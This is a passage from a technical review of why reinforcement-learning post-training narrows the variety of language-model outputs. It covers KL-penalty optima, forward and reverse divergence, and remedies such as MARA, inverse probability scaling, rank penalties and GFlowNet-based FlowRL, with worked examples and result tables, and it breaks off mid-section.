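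How developers prompt a teacher model may matter more than how many teachers they use. In a controlled test, Springer and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to generate training sets of about 200,000 stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. Ordinary SFT produced models with more varied outputs when the data covered more topics, while the variety of the annotated models' outputs depended much less on the number of topics. A developer with only one teacher can get more varied data by asking it to write about a wide range of topics.

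Even a good sample of human answers protects variety only while the model learns to imitate it. Preference tuning then moves the model towards a different distribution, determined by the reward, the reference model and β. Skobelev and colleagues point out that if this distribution is narrower than the human one, collecting more preference data will not close the gap.

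## What a reward with a KL penalty asks a model to become

Better preference data can't widen a model's answers if the training objective itself favours a narrow distribution. We can find out whether it does by working out what distribution a perfectly trained model would have.

If a model is trained only to maximise its average reward, and one answer has the highest reward, the best possible model gives that answer every time, because any probability it gives to another answer lowers the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". They point out that better exploration would not prevent it, because the optimum would be the same even if training sampled every possible text. A reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent it either. If several answers tie for the highest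 reward, the best model uses only those, and any division of probability among them earns the same average reward.

The KL penalty in RLHF changes the problem. Its optimum, as before, is π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting π* into the objective and rearranging gives

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the model being trained, so raising the left side means reducing the model's divergence from π*. Training with a KL penalty therefore has a fixed target distribution, π*, much as the target in pretraining is the distribution of the training text.

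Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and π* as the posterior. They think this reading explains why the penalty can preserve the original model's fluency and diversity. It also separates two ways a developer can fail, by choosing a bad target or by not reaching a good one.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues found that the target is often very narrow at the settings developers use. Korbak and colleagues had not worked out how diverse it is at those settings.

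### Comparing two answers at the optimum

Z is a sum over every possible text, which makes π* hard to compute. But Z cancels when one divides the probability of one answer by that of another:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

The first term on the right compares the two answers' probabilities under the reference model. The second is the difference in their rewards, divided by β. If all the answers within each mode have the same reward, the formula also works for two modes, with each mode's total reference probability in place of a single answer's.

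#### Equal reference probabilities

If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the first term is zero and only the reward gap divided by β counts. This is how a 60% majority of raters became a 98% share at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. To keep the odds below ten to one at that β, the two rewards would have to be within 0.0023 of each other. Reward model scores are rarely that close, even for two answers a person would find equally good.

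A larger β makes the odds more even but also keeps more probability on bad answers. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, all equally likely under the reference model. One has a reward of 1, another 0.9, and the other 98 have 0.

| β | Best answer | Second-best answer | The 98 bad answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.005% | practically none |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 5% | 88% |

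GX-Chen and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained a simple distribution over 100 tokens. With a low β, the distribution collapsed onto the highest-reward token. A high β covered the good tokens better, though still imperfectly, but left more probability on poor ones. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus leads to the same problem, because the optimal distribution still depends exponentially on the reward.

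#### Equal rewards

RLVR usually gives correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. Any two correct answers therefore get the same reward, so the second term is zero whatever the value of β, and the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as under the reference model. For example, if the reference model solves a problem with strategy A in 9% of its attempts and strategy B in 1%, and fails in the other 90%, the optimal policy still uses A nine times as often as B.

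| Distribution | Strategy A | Strategy B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Target at β = 1 | 21% | 2% | 77% |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.04% |
| Target at β = 0.001 | 90% | 10% | practically none |

A is nine times as common as B in every row. As β shrinks, the target approaches the distribution produced by sampling from the reference model and discarding the wrong answers.

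GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse because the target never promotes a rare correct answer over a common one. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the stronger claim in its abstract that equal rewards tend to give targets concentrated on a single region of high reward. That is true only if the reference model's correct answers are already concentrated there. In the example, the chance that two correct answers use different strategies is 18% under both the reference model and the target. This target is poor for a user who wants equal coverage of good answers, but it reproduces exactly the variety that the reference model had among its correct answers.

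Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* that every correct mode is at least as probable at this optimum as under the reference model. In the table, both strategies become more common, and only wrong answers lose probability. A model at the optimum would therefore match or exceed its reference model's pass@k on every problem and at every k.

Yue and colleagues nevertheless found that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts. The target for right-or-wrong rewards can't explain this. Some of those training runs may have had no KL penalty, in which case dropping strategy B would carry no penalty, or the runs may not have reached their target.

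#### Different rewards and different probabilities

When a rare answer has a higher reward than a common one, the two terms pull in opposite directions, and β determines which is larger. The two answers are equally likely at

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

In an example by GX-Chen and colleagues, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05. The rare one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95, so it starts out 6.7 times less likely. The preference should flip at β = 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.132, and in their simulation it did flip between 0.15 and 0.10. The formula gives these odds:

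| β | Odds at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 for the common answer |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 for the common answer |
| 0.132 | about even |
| 0.10 | 1.8 to 1 for the rare answer |
| 0.01 | about 10 billion to 1 for the rare answer |

The model gives both answers regularly only when β is within a narrow range, and that range is specific to this pair. A third good answer would usually need a different β to be as likely as either of the others, so a developer generally can't get even coverage by tuning β.

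### Forward and reverse divergence

A common explanation for mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises. According to this account, minimising the reverse divergence is "mode-seeking" and minimising the forward divergence is "mass-covering", so developers should switch from the reverse to the forward.

Suppose the target has two separate peaks and the model can only be a single bell curve. The reverse divergence heavily penalises the model for producing outputs that are nearly impossible under the target, so the best curve sits on one peak. The forward divergence heavily penalises missing any of the target's outputs, so the best curve stretches across both peaks and the gap between them.

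Both results are compromises because a bell curve has only one peak and cannot match a target with two. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a model that could set the probability of each outcome separately. Minimising either divergence then recovered both peaks, because both divergences reach zero only when the model matches the target. A large language model is not perfectly flexible, but it can easily represent two different answers to one question. If it has learned to match a target with one peak, its output has one peak because of the target's shape, not the direction of the divergence.

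There is a second problem with the proposed switch. A developer who replaces the usual penalty with the forward divergence maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

and this is not the same as minimising a forward divergence from the model to some better target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, no fixed target distribution would make the two equivalent. If the reference model gives some probability to an answer with the highest reward, the optimum is

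π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio here too.

The direction of the KL penalty does matter when rewards are unequal. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the table gives the second answer's share at each optimum.

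| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | practically zero | 0.5% |

At low β, the forward penalty is much gentler, and an answer with a 0.5% share would turn up regularly in a few hundred samples. But the first answer still gets nearly all the probability, so coverage isn't as broad as the label "mass-covering" suggests.

*Beyond Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, still attributes the narrowing under GRPO to the mode-seeking behaviour of the reverse divergence, and *The Choice of Divergence* treats the choice between divergences as a neglected key to the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO's penalty may in practice have accidentally estimated the forward divergence, which would make the reverse penalty a less likely cause. Their own argument concerns only the optimum, so training methods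 based on the forward divergence could still help a model move towards it, for instance by showing it good answers that it would seldom produce itself.

### Small probabilities that never reach zero

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty rules out mode collapse. They train a generator to write faulty steps into mathematical solutions and a checker to spot them. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, then π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is also above zero for every answer, so they conclude that the generator can't collapse onto one answer or a few.

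The premise is correct, but a probability above zero can still be far too small to matter. In the earlier example with odds of e¹⁰⁰ to 1, a computer drawing a billion answers every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have drawn the less likely one. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward answers as the penalty shrinks.

Their settings are low enough for this to happen. They give the KL penalty and an added entropy bonus a weight of 0.01 each. According to a formula in GX-Chen and colleagues' appendix, using both terms divides the reward by the sum of the two weights, here 0.02. The generator gets a reward of 1 for an error that fools the checker and 0 for one the checker catches. If one kind of error always works and another works half the time, their average rewards differ by 0.5, which becomes 25 when divided by 0.02.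 If the starting model made both errors equally often, the odds would then favor the first by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, to 1.

In a real run, the checker would learn to recognise the successful error, and the generator would have to produce different ones. That competition may well preserve some variety, but it is separate from the penalty.

### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

If a narrow target is the problem, a developer can choose a wider one. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the condition under which two answers are equally likely at the optimum and adjust the rewards so that all good answers meet it. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds these steps to an ordinary reinforcement learning update:

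1. The model writes a batch of answers, and the usual reward function scores them.
2. A threshold τ separates good answers from the rest. It can be a fixed number or a high percentile of the batch's rewards.
3. Among the good answers, the one with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor, z.
4. Each good answer y gets a new reward, r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
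5. All other answers keep their rewards, and the update proceeds as usual.

Consider a batch of four answers with β = 0.1 and τ = 0.8. A, B and C are good, and A is the anchor because it is the most probable of the three. B is four times less likely than A under the reference model, so its new reward is 0.9 + 0.1 · log 4, or 1.04. The last two columns show how the optimum would divide its probability among the four answers.

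| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | New reward | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 59% | 33% |
| B | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 40% | 33% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1% | 33% |
| D | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The good answers' shares are equal because the bonus cancels the reference probability. For every good answer y, π_ref(y) · exp(new reward/β) equals π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β), which doesn't depend on y. D stays rare although it was the most likely answer at the start.

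The adjustment is very small at a typical β. With β = 0.001, a correct answer ten times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.0023. The method uses only probabilities that a standard training run with a KL penalty already computes, so it needs no embeddings and no judge to decide whether two answers differ.

One drawback of the method is that it erases differences in quality above the threshold, so C, the weakest of the three good answers, gets the highest reward. The threshold therefore has to be high enough that any answer above it is acceptable. Another drawback is that the proof of equal shares assumes a fixed anchor, but the anchor comes from the current batch and can change from one update to the next.

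A more basic limitation is that MARA evens out the probabilities of individual texts, but modes are clusters of texts. Suppose there are 1,000 acceptable ways to write out strategy A and only 10 for strategy B. Giving every text equal probability gives A 99% of the total. If the reference model had divided its correct answers 75/25 between the two strategies, MARA's target would be less varied than the ordinary one. A related concern is that longer answers tend to get larger bonuses because they tend to have lower reference probabilities.

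### Numbers, chat answers and molecules

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a task where each mode is a single short answer. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter model, to choose 1 or 2 at random with equal probability. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds.

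Most runs learned to give valid answers nearly every time. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. Many of the MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often, and their answers were just as likely to be valid. MARA had this advantage with both the reverse and the forward penalty.

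The second test used open-ended chat requests, whose answers no program can check. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, against a reward model and evaluated it on separate prompts with a different reward model. They added MARA to an algorithm similar to RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, so plain RLOO is the fairest comparison.

| Model | Reward in training | Reward on test prompts | Distinct n-grams (EAD) | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
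|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA's answers had more varied wording than RLOO's and higher rewards on the test prompts. Semantic diversity fell below the base model's level under every training method. It was lowest for MARA with the usual reverse penalty, though the differences among the four trained models are within the margin of error. MARA compared better on the number of distinct kinds of answer, but only the version with the forward penalty was clearly ahead of RLOO, by about twice the standard error of the difference. These results fit the pattern that could be expected from a method that evens out texts, with variety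 increasing more in wording than in meaning.

The third test was in drug discovery. A chemical language model writes molecules as strings of characters, and simulations score each molecule for how strongly it should bind to a target and how easily a chemist could make it. Because the simulations take a lot of computation, researchers want as many different good molecules as possible from a fixed number of evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for this purpose, and ran each version five times on two tasks. The table shows the number of unique molecules above two reward thresholds and #Circles, a measure of how many structurally different groups those molecules cover.

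| Task and threshold | Unique molecules, REINVENT | Unique molecules, MARA | #Circles, REINVENT | #Circles, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 67 | 59 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 7 | 6 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 35 | 36 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 8 | 8 |

MARA found 4% to 12% more good molecules on average and needed fewer evaluations to find them, although results varied a lot between runs. The additional molecules did not cover more structural groups. As in the chat test, MARA increased the number of different good outputs more reliably than the number of kinds of output.

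### What the optimum leaves unexplained

The test with 1 and 2 supports MARA but fits poorly with MARA's underlying theory. Both numbers had a reward of 1, so according to the equal-reward case, the ordinary runs should have kept the base model's ratio between them at every β. Nearly all of those runs ended with a single number instead.

One possible explanation is that the base model almost never answered 2. GX-Chen and colleagues say that 1 was more likely under the base model but do not report by how much in the main text or in the appendix on this experiment. If the base model gave 1 in 90% of its valid answers, a model at the optimum would still give 2 about 50 times in 500. For a model at the optimum to give 2 less than once in 500 answers on average, the base model would have to give 1 more than 499 times as often as 2. Sampling a few thousand answers from the base model would show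 whether it did.

The optimum always favours the number that the base model favours, so even an extreme ratio could not explain a run that ended with only the number 2. GX-Chen and colleagues write that most runs collapsed onto 1, which suggests that at least one may have collapsed onto 2. If so, that run did not reach the optimum.

The rearranged objective shows why a run could stop so far from its target. A model's score falls short of the best possible by β · KL(π ‖ π*), so when β is small, even a badly collapsed model scores almost as well as the optimum. Suppose a valid answer earns a reward of 1, and the base model's valid answers are 90% 1s and 10% 2s. At β = 0.001, a model that always answers 1 falls short by about 0.0001, and one that always answers 2 by about 0.0023. At β = 0.03, the shortfalls are still only 0.003 and 0.07, so restoring the missing number would raise the score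 very little.

The same is true of MARA. Its target in this test is an even split, but at β = 0.001 a model that gives only one number falls short of that target by just 0.0007. The wider target therefore can't fully explain why many MARA runs kept both numbers. The updates made during a run must also affect where it ends.

A weak incentive to restore variety does not explain why training removes it. The penalty in a developer's code may differ from the one in the formula. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study how each version of the penalty must be weighted to give the intended gradient when the training samples come from an older copy of the model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the pressure created by maximising average reward,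 which the KL penalty only opposes. Fan and colleagues show that an update from a finite batch can make a correct answer less likely simply because the batch did not include it.

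## How policy updates favour answers that are already common

An update rule can make one correct answer displace another even when both earn the same reward. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu trace this to a feedback loop in which common answers get larger updates and so become even more common. The loop is real, but their conclusion that collapse is inevitable whenever training maximises average reward is too broad.

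### The feedback loop

Sinha and colleagues replace the language model with a table that holds one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible answer to one prompt. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

Training moves all the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, in tiny steps and without sampling error. Each logit then rises at a rate of p_i · a_i, where a_i is the answer's advantage. The factor p_i appears because an answer affects the average only as often as the model gives it. For any two answers, it follows that

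d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Suppose right answers A and B have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has a probability of 0.2. With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average reward is 0.8, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.2. A's logit rises at a rate of 0.10 and B's at 0.06, so the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's grows at 0.04, even though their rewards are equal.

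The loop can even make the best answer less likely. Suppose a common answer has a probability of 0.7 and a reward of 0.9, a rarer one has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and a wrong one has the remaining 0.2 and a reward of 0. The common answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.119 and the rarer one's at only 0.027, so the rarer answer's probability falls even though it has the highest reward.

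*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. It proves that REINFORCE, the basic method from which PPO and GRPO descend, drives that answer's probability close to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this. If the penalty is weak enough to permit a nearly optimal final model, it raises the best answer's probability again only after most of the damage has happened.

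### Is collapse inevitable?

When every answer is simply right or wrong, a right answer's advantage equals the share of wrong answers. A and B therefore drift apart at a rate equal to that share times p_A − p_B, and the drift slows as the model stops making mistakes. Solving the equations for the example gives these figures, with training time in arbitrary units:

| Wrong answers | A | B | Ratio of A to B | Drift | Training time |
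|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2% | 73% | 25% | 3.0 | 0.01 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 9.5 | 0.0008 | 570 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 3% | 28 | 0.0001 | 5,300 |

The ratio keeps growing, so A would take over completely in this idealised setting if training continued forever. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under the same kind of update, worse options vanish and any initial gap between equally good ones keeps widening. But the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time, far more slowly than the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe. A run that stops at 98% accuracy has moved the split among right answers from 63/37 to 75/25. In this setting, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation speeds up training but doesn't change the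 split at any given accuracy.

Training reduces diversity much more on hard problems, because there are more mistakes to remove. Suppose the base model gives correct answer A 9% of the time, correct answer B 1% of the time, and 90 different wrong answers 1% of the time each. When training has raised its accuracy to 90%, A is about 680 times as common as B, and B's probability has fallen from 1% to 0.13%. The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept the original ratio of nine to one. A loss of diversity on this scale could help explain why base models overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts.

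These results depend on the update rule. A natural-gradient update measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, instead of by how much the logits change. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives its general form, which for a single choice of answer is

new p_i ∝ old p_i · exp(η · r_i)

where η is the step size. Both right answers get the same multiplier. With η = 1, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08, and the ratio of A to B stays at five to three however many steps follow. The abstract of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes the log ratio as changing linearly with the difference in rewards, whatever the optimisation algorithm. That description fits the natural-gradient update, under which equally good answers do not drift, and does not fit the formula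 that the paper proves.

Huang and colleagues propose approximating this kind of update by repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest version of the model being trained. Each stage can then use a strong KL penalty, and the small improvements add up. They prove that, in simplified versions of PPO, GRPO and the method behind the Kimi models, the best answers keep most of their probability as long as training changes only the weights on fixed features. The guarantee covers the best answers' combined probability, so a model could satisfy it while giving only one of them.

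The theorem also doesn't cover training with an entropy bonus. Sinha and colleagues write that their formula holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties "as long as the objective remains expected return", but adding either one changes the objective. With a bonus of weight τ, the optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), so A and B end up equal. At τ = 0.1, each would have 50%, and the wrong answer 0.002%. At the start of the example, the bonus reduces the log ratio at a rate of 0.022 while the loop increases it at 0.04, so A still gains. The loop weakens as wrong answers disappear, but the effect of the bonus does not, so B catches up.

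The theorem therefore supports the narrower claim that plain gradient ascent on average reward widens any probability gap between equally good answers while the model still makes mistakes. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that answers in a language model, unlike entries in a table, share parameters, so an update to one answer changes the probability of similar ones.

### Right answers that a batch misses

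In practice, developers estimate each update from a small group of samples. A right answer with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight. If it does not appear, nothing reinforces it, and it loses probability whenever the update makes the other answers more likely. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, by Lochab, Li and Zhang, states that an answer is unlikely to recover once its probability is well below 1/K, where K is the number of samples in the group.

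Sampling can also make one answer dominate when none was more common at the start. Lochab and colleagues ran GRPO on a small softmax model with several equally likely right outputs, and it collapsed onto whichever one the early samples happened to favour. This could explain why a model trained to choose between 1 and 2 might end up giving only the number that its base model gave less often. They compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball adds more of the same colour. The comparison fits the self-reinforcement better than the collapse, because the colours in a classic urn settle at random shares and none has to take over.

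*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates two biases towards correct answers with a higher base probability. These answers are more likely to gain probability, and their gains are larger, in direct proportion to their base probability. Proportional gains alone would leave the ratios between answers unchanged (raising 0.5 and 0.3 by 10% gives 0.55 and 0.33), so the narrowing must come from which answers gain at all.

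Imitation does not have this problem if the training data contain each right answer equally often. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares REINFORCE with maximum likelihood, the loss used in SFT, for two right answers, and finds that only REINFORCE scales each update by the answer's probability. In the example where A has probability 0.5 and B has 0.3, maximum likelihood would leave A's logit unchanged and raise B's at a rate of 0.4.

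### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues remove the probability factor by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, a correction they call inverse probability scaling (IPS). An outcome that appears half as often gets twice the reward per appearance. The two effects cancel, and the update becomes the same as maximum likelihood with each outcome weighted by its reward. The log ratio then changes at a rate of

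(r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) · R

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. In the example this is −0.4, so A's lead shrinks. If no reward is negative, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

A real run cannot compute the exact probability of an outcome, so IPS-GRPO estimates it from the group:

1. The model writes a group of G answers, and a program sorts them by outcome.
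2. The program calculates each outcome's share of the group.
3. It divides each reward by that share, or by a minimum ε if the share is smaller.
4. An ordinary GRPO update follows, using the scaled rewards.

Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, six with outcome A and two with outcome B. Ordinary GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. Scaling divides each answer's reward by its outcome's share of the group, so A's reward becomes 1/0.75, or 1.33, and B's becomes 1/0.25, or 4. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.15, so each A has an advantage of −0.58 and each B has an advantage of +1.73. The update makes A less likely, even though it is correct, because it appears too often in the group. If all eight answers were A, their scaled rewards would be equal and nothing would change, so the method cannot bring back an outcome that no longer appears in the samples.

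#### Grids and hypotheses

Sinha and colleagues first tested IPS-GRPO on a grid where an agent starts in one corner, increases one coordinate at a time and decides when to stop. The two-dimensional version has four equally good regions. GRPO ended up in one of them, while IPS-GRPO reached all four. IPS-GRPO also reduced the error against the target distribution, in which the probability of each outcome is proportional to its reward, from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with 16 good regions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

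In another grid, two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to the first and seven to the second. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training, but later reached the first nearly every time. With IPS-GRPO, the policy still reached both about equally often. Grouping by outcome would also avoid MARA's bias towards strategies that can be worded in many ways.

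Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, was tested on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid hypotheses. The tasks were to propose causal graphs that fit the results of interventions, block structures that match a view from above, and logical expressions that fit a set of observations. All the valid answers to each problem are known, and the table shows the percentage of them that the model found after each kind of training, averaged over five runs. The FlowRL method tries to match a whole distribution of rewards.

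| Training | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, but the comparison leaves out the model before training, so it doesn't show whether GRPO removed valid answers or the model already seldom gave them. The result also depends on the settings. The 43.9% for causal graphs is the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO recovered 17.6%, barely more than GRPO. At ε = 0.2, groups of 16, 32 and 64 gave 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%. A simple trade-off between noise and accuracy does not explain this uneven pattern.

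#### Molecules

For drug discovery, Sinha and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm in REINVENT with IPS-GRPO. Over three runs on the SYNTH task, the average number of unique molecules with a reward above 0.80 rose from 5,695 to 7,371, and the number above 0.85 rose from 418 to 1,580. On ALL-AMIDE, REINVENT found one molecule above 0.80 and IPS-GRPO found 1,478.

The baseline may have been unusually weak. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments on tasks with the same names, plain REINVENT found about as many molecules above 0.85 on SYNTH as IPS-GRPO did in this paper, and thousands above 0.80 on ALL-AMIDE, although the budgets and other settings may have differed. It is also unclear how much the scaling contributed. If every distinct molecule counts as its own outcome and a batch contains no repeats, IPS multiplies all the rewards by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that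 factor. A comparison with plain GRPO would have separated the effect of the scaling from that of the change of algorithm, but the paper reports none for molecules.

### Rewarding unlikely answers

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found a similar bias in theorem proving. They used GRPO to train a 2024 DeepSeek prover on 9,600 statements in Lean. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof, which rules out lucky answers reached by faulty reasoning. The trained model did better than the starting model with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred.

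To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the 32 sampled proofs of each theorem by probability. Over training, the common correct proofs often became more likely, but the rarest almost never did. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because GRPO's loss gives a rare proof the same weight as a common one once it has been sampled. The feedback loop explains why the model seldom samples rare answers, but not why the ones it does sample fail to become more likely. One possible reason is that proofs share the model's parameters, so a common proof may also benefit from updates to the many proofs that resemble it.

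Their remedy is a small penalty for being likely:

r_i = R_i · [1 − 0.25 · (G − rank_i) / G]

Here R_i is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, and the most probable proof in the group has rank 0. In a group of 32, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable and 0.99 if it is the least probable. The method needs no rule for grouping proofs by strategy. The researchers skip groups in which the proofs are all right or all wrong. They say that correctness still determines the direction of each update, but this isn't quite true when nearly all the proofs are right. If the only wrong proof among 32 is the least probable one, the average reward is 0.84, so the most probable proof, with a reward of 0.75, gets a negative advantage even though it is correct.

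Taking several gradient steps on each batch also helped. The first steps push common proofs to GRPO's clipping limit, so later steps act mainly on the rare ones. Each extra pass over a batch added about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise took about 190, and four passes made training unstable.

| Training | Training theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
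| Two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| Rank penalty | 8,023 |
| Rank penalty and two passes | 8,065 |

The last three versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong as the GRPO baseline's. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone prevented the drop in success rate at many attempts but barely improved on the starting model. In a larger experiment, the combined method raised pass@128 on 200 unseen theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%, close to the 87.5% of DeepSeek's reinforcement-trained prover. The model also produced more distinct proofs during training, though proofs with different text can still use the same idea.

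Lochab and colleagues instead redistribute the advantage among correct answers without changing its total. If a group has n correct answers, each gets the usual advantage multiplied by

n · [(1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/p_i) / Σ(1/p_k)]

For two correct answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and τ = 0.5, the multipliers are 0.875 and 1.125. Correct answers never get a negative advantage. When a whole group is correct, the usual advantage is zero, so neither this method nor the rank penalty has any effect, whereas IPS-GRPO still evens out the outcomes. This method's formula, as written, can also put too much weight on one text, because long solutions can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude and the least likely one would then receive almost all of the share controlled by τ.

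Average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with GRPO for three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Average pass@1 was almost the same for the two larger models and two points lower for the smallest. The largest gain the paper highlights, ten points on the AIME 2024 competition, amounts to three of 30 problems. In the same tests, *F-GRPO* (2026), which reduces the weight of prompts that the model usually answers correctly, raised average pass@64 by 1.5 to 3.2 points.

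### Generative flow networks

IPS corrects an ordinary reinforcement learning update so that the model samples outputs in proportion to their reward. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) had designed a training method with the same goal in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. They wanted varied batches of candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests, and maximising reward tends to produce a single candidate.

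A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and treats probability like water flowing through pipes. Each partly built object is a junction, and each finished object is an outlet. *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025) gives the balance condition that the flow into every unfinished object equals the flow out of it. The flow into a finished object equals its reward. At each junction, the model chooses each next step with probability equal to its share of the outgoing flow.

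Suppose object X has a reward of 3 and object Y a reward of 1, and construction begins with step a or step b. Step a leads only to X, while step b can lead to either. The total flow is 4. One solution sends 1.5 through step a and 2.5 through step b, which then sends 1.5 to X and 1 to Y. The model therefore chooses step a 37.5% of the time. After step b, it continues to X with a probability of 60%, so it builds X 37.5% + 62.5% × 60% = 75% of the time, which is X's share of the total reward, regardless of how many routes lead to it.

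Text is simpler because only one sequence of tokens leads to each answer. The conditions then reduce to a single equation for the whole answer, Z · π(y) = reward(y), where Z is the total flow. Training minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, a loss called trajectory balance.

### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted this loss to language models that write long solutions. Their loss for each answer is

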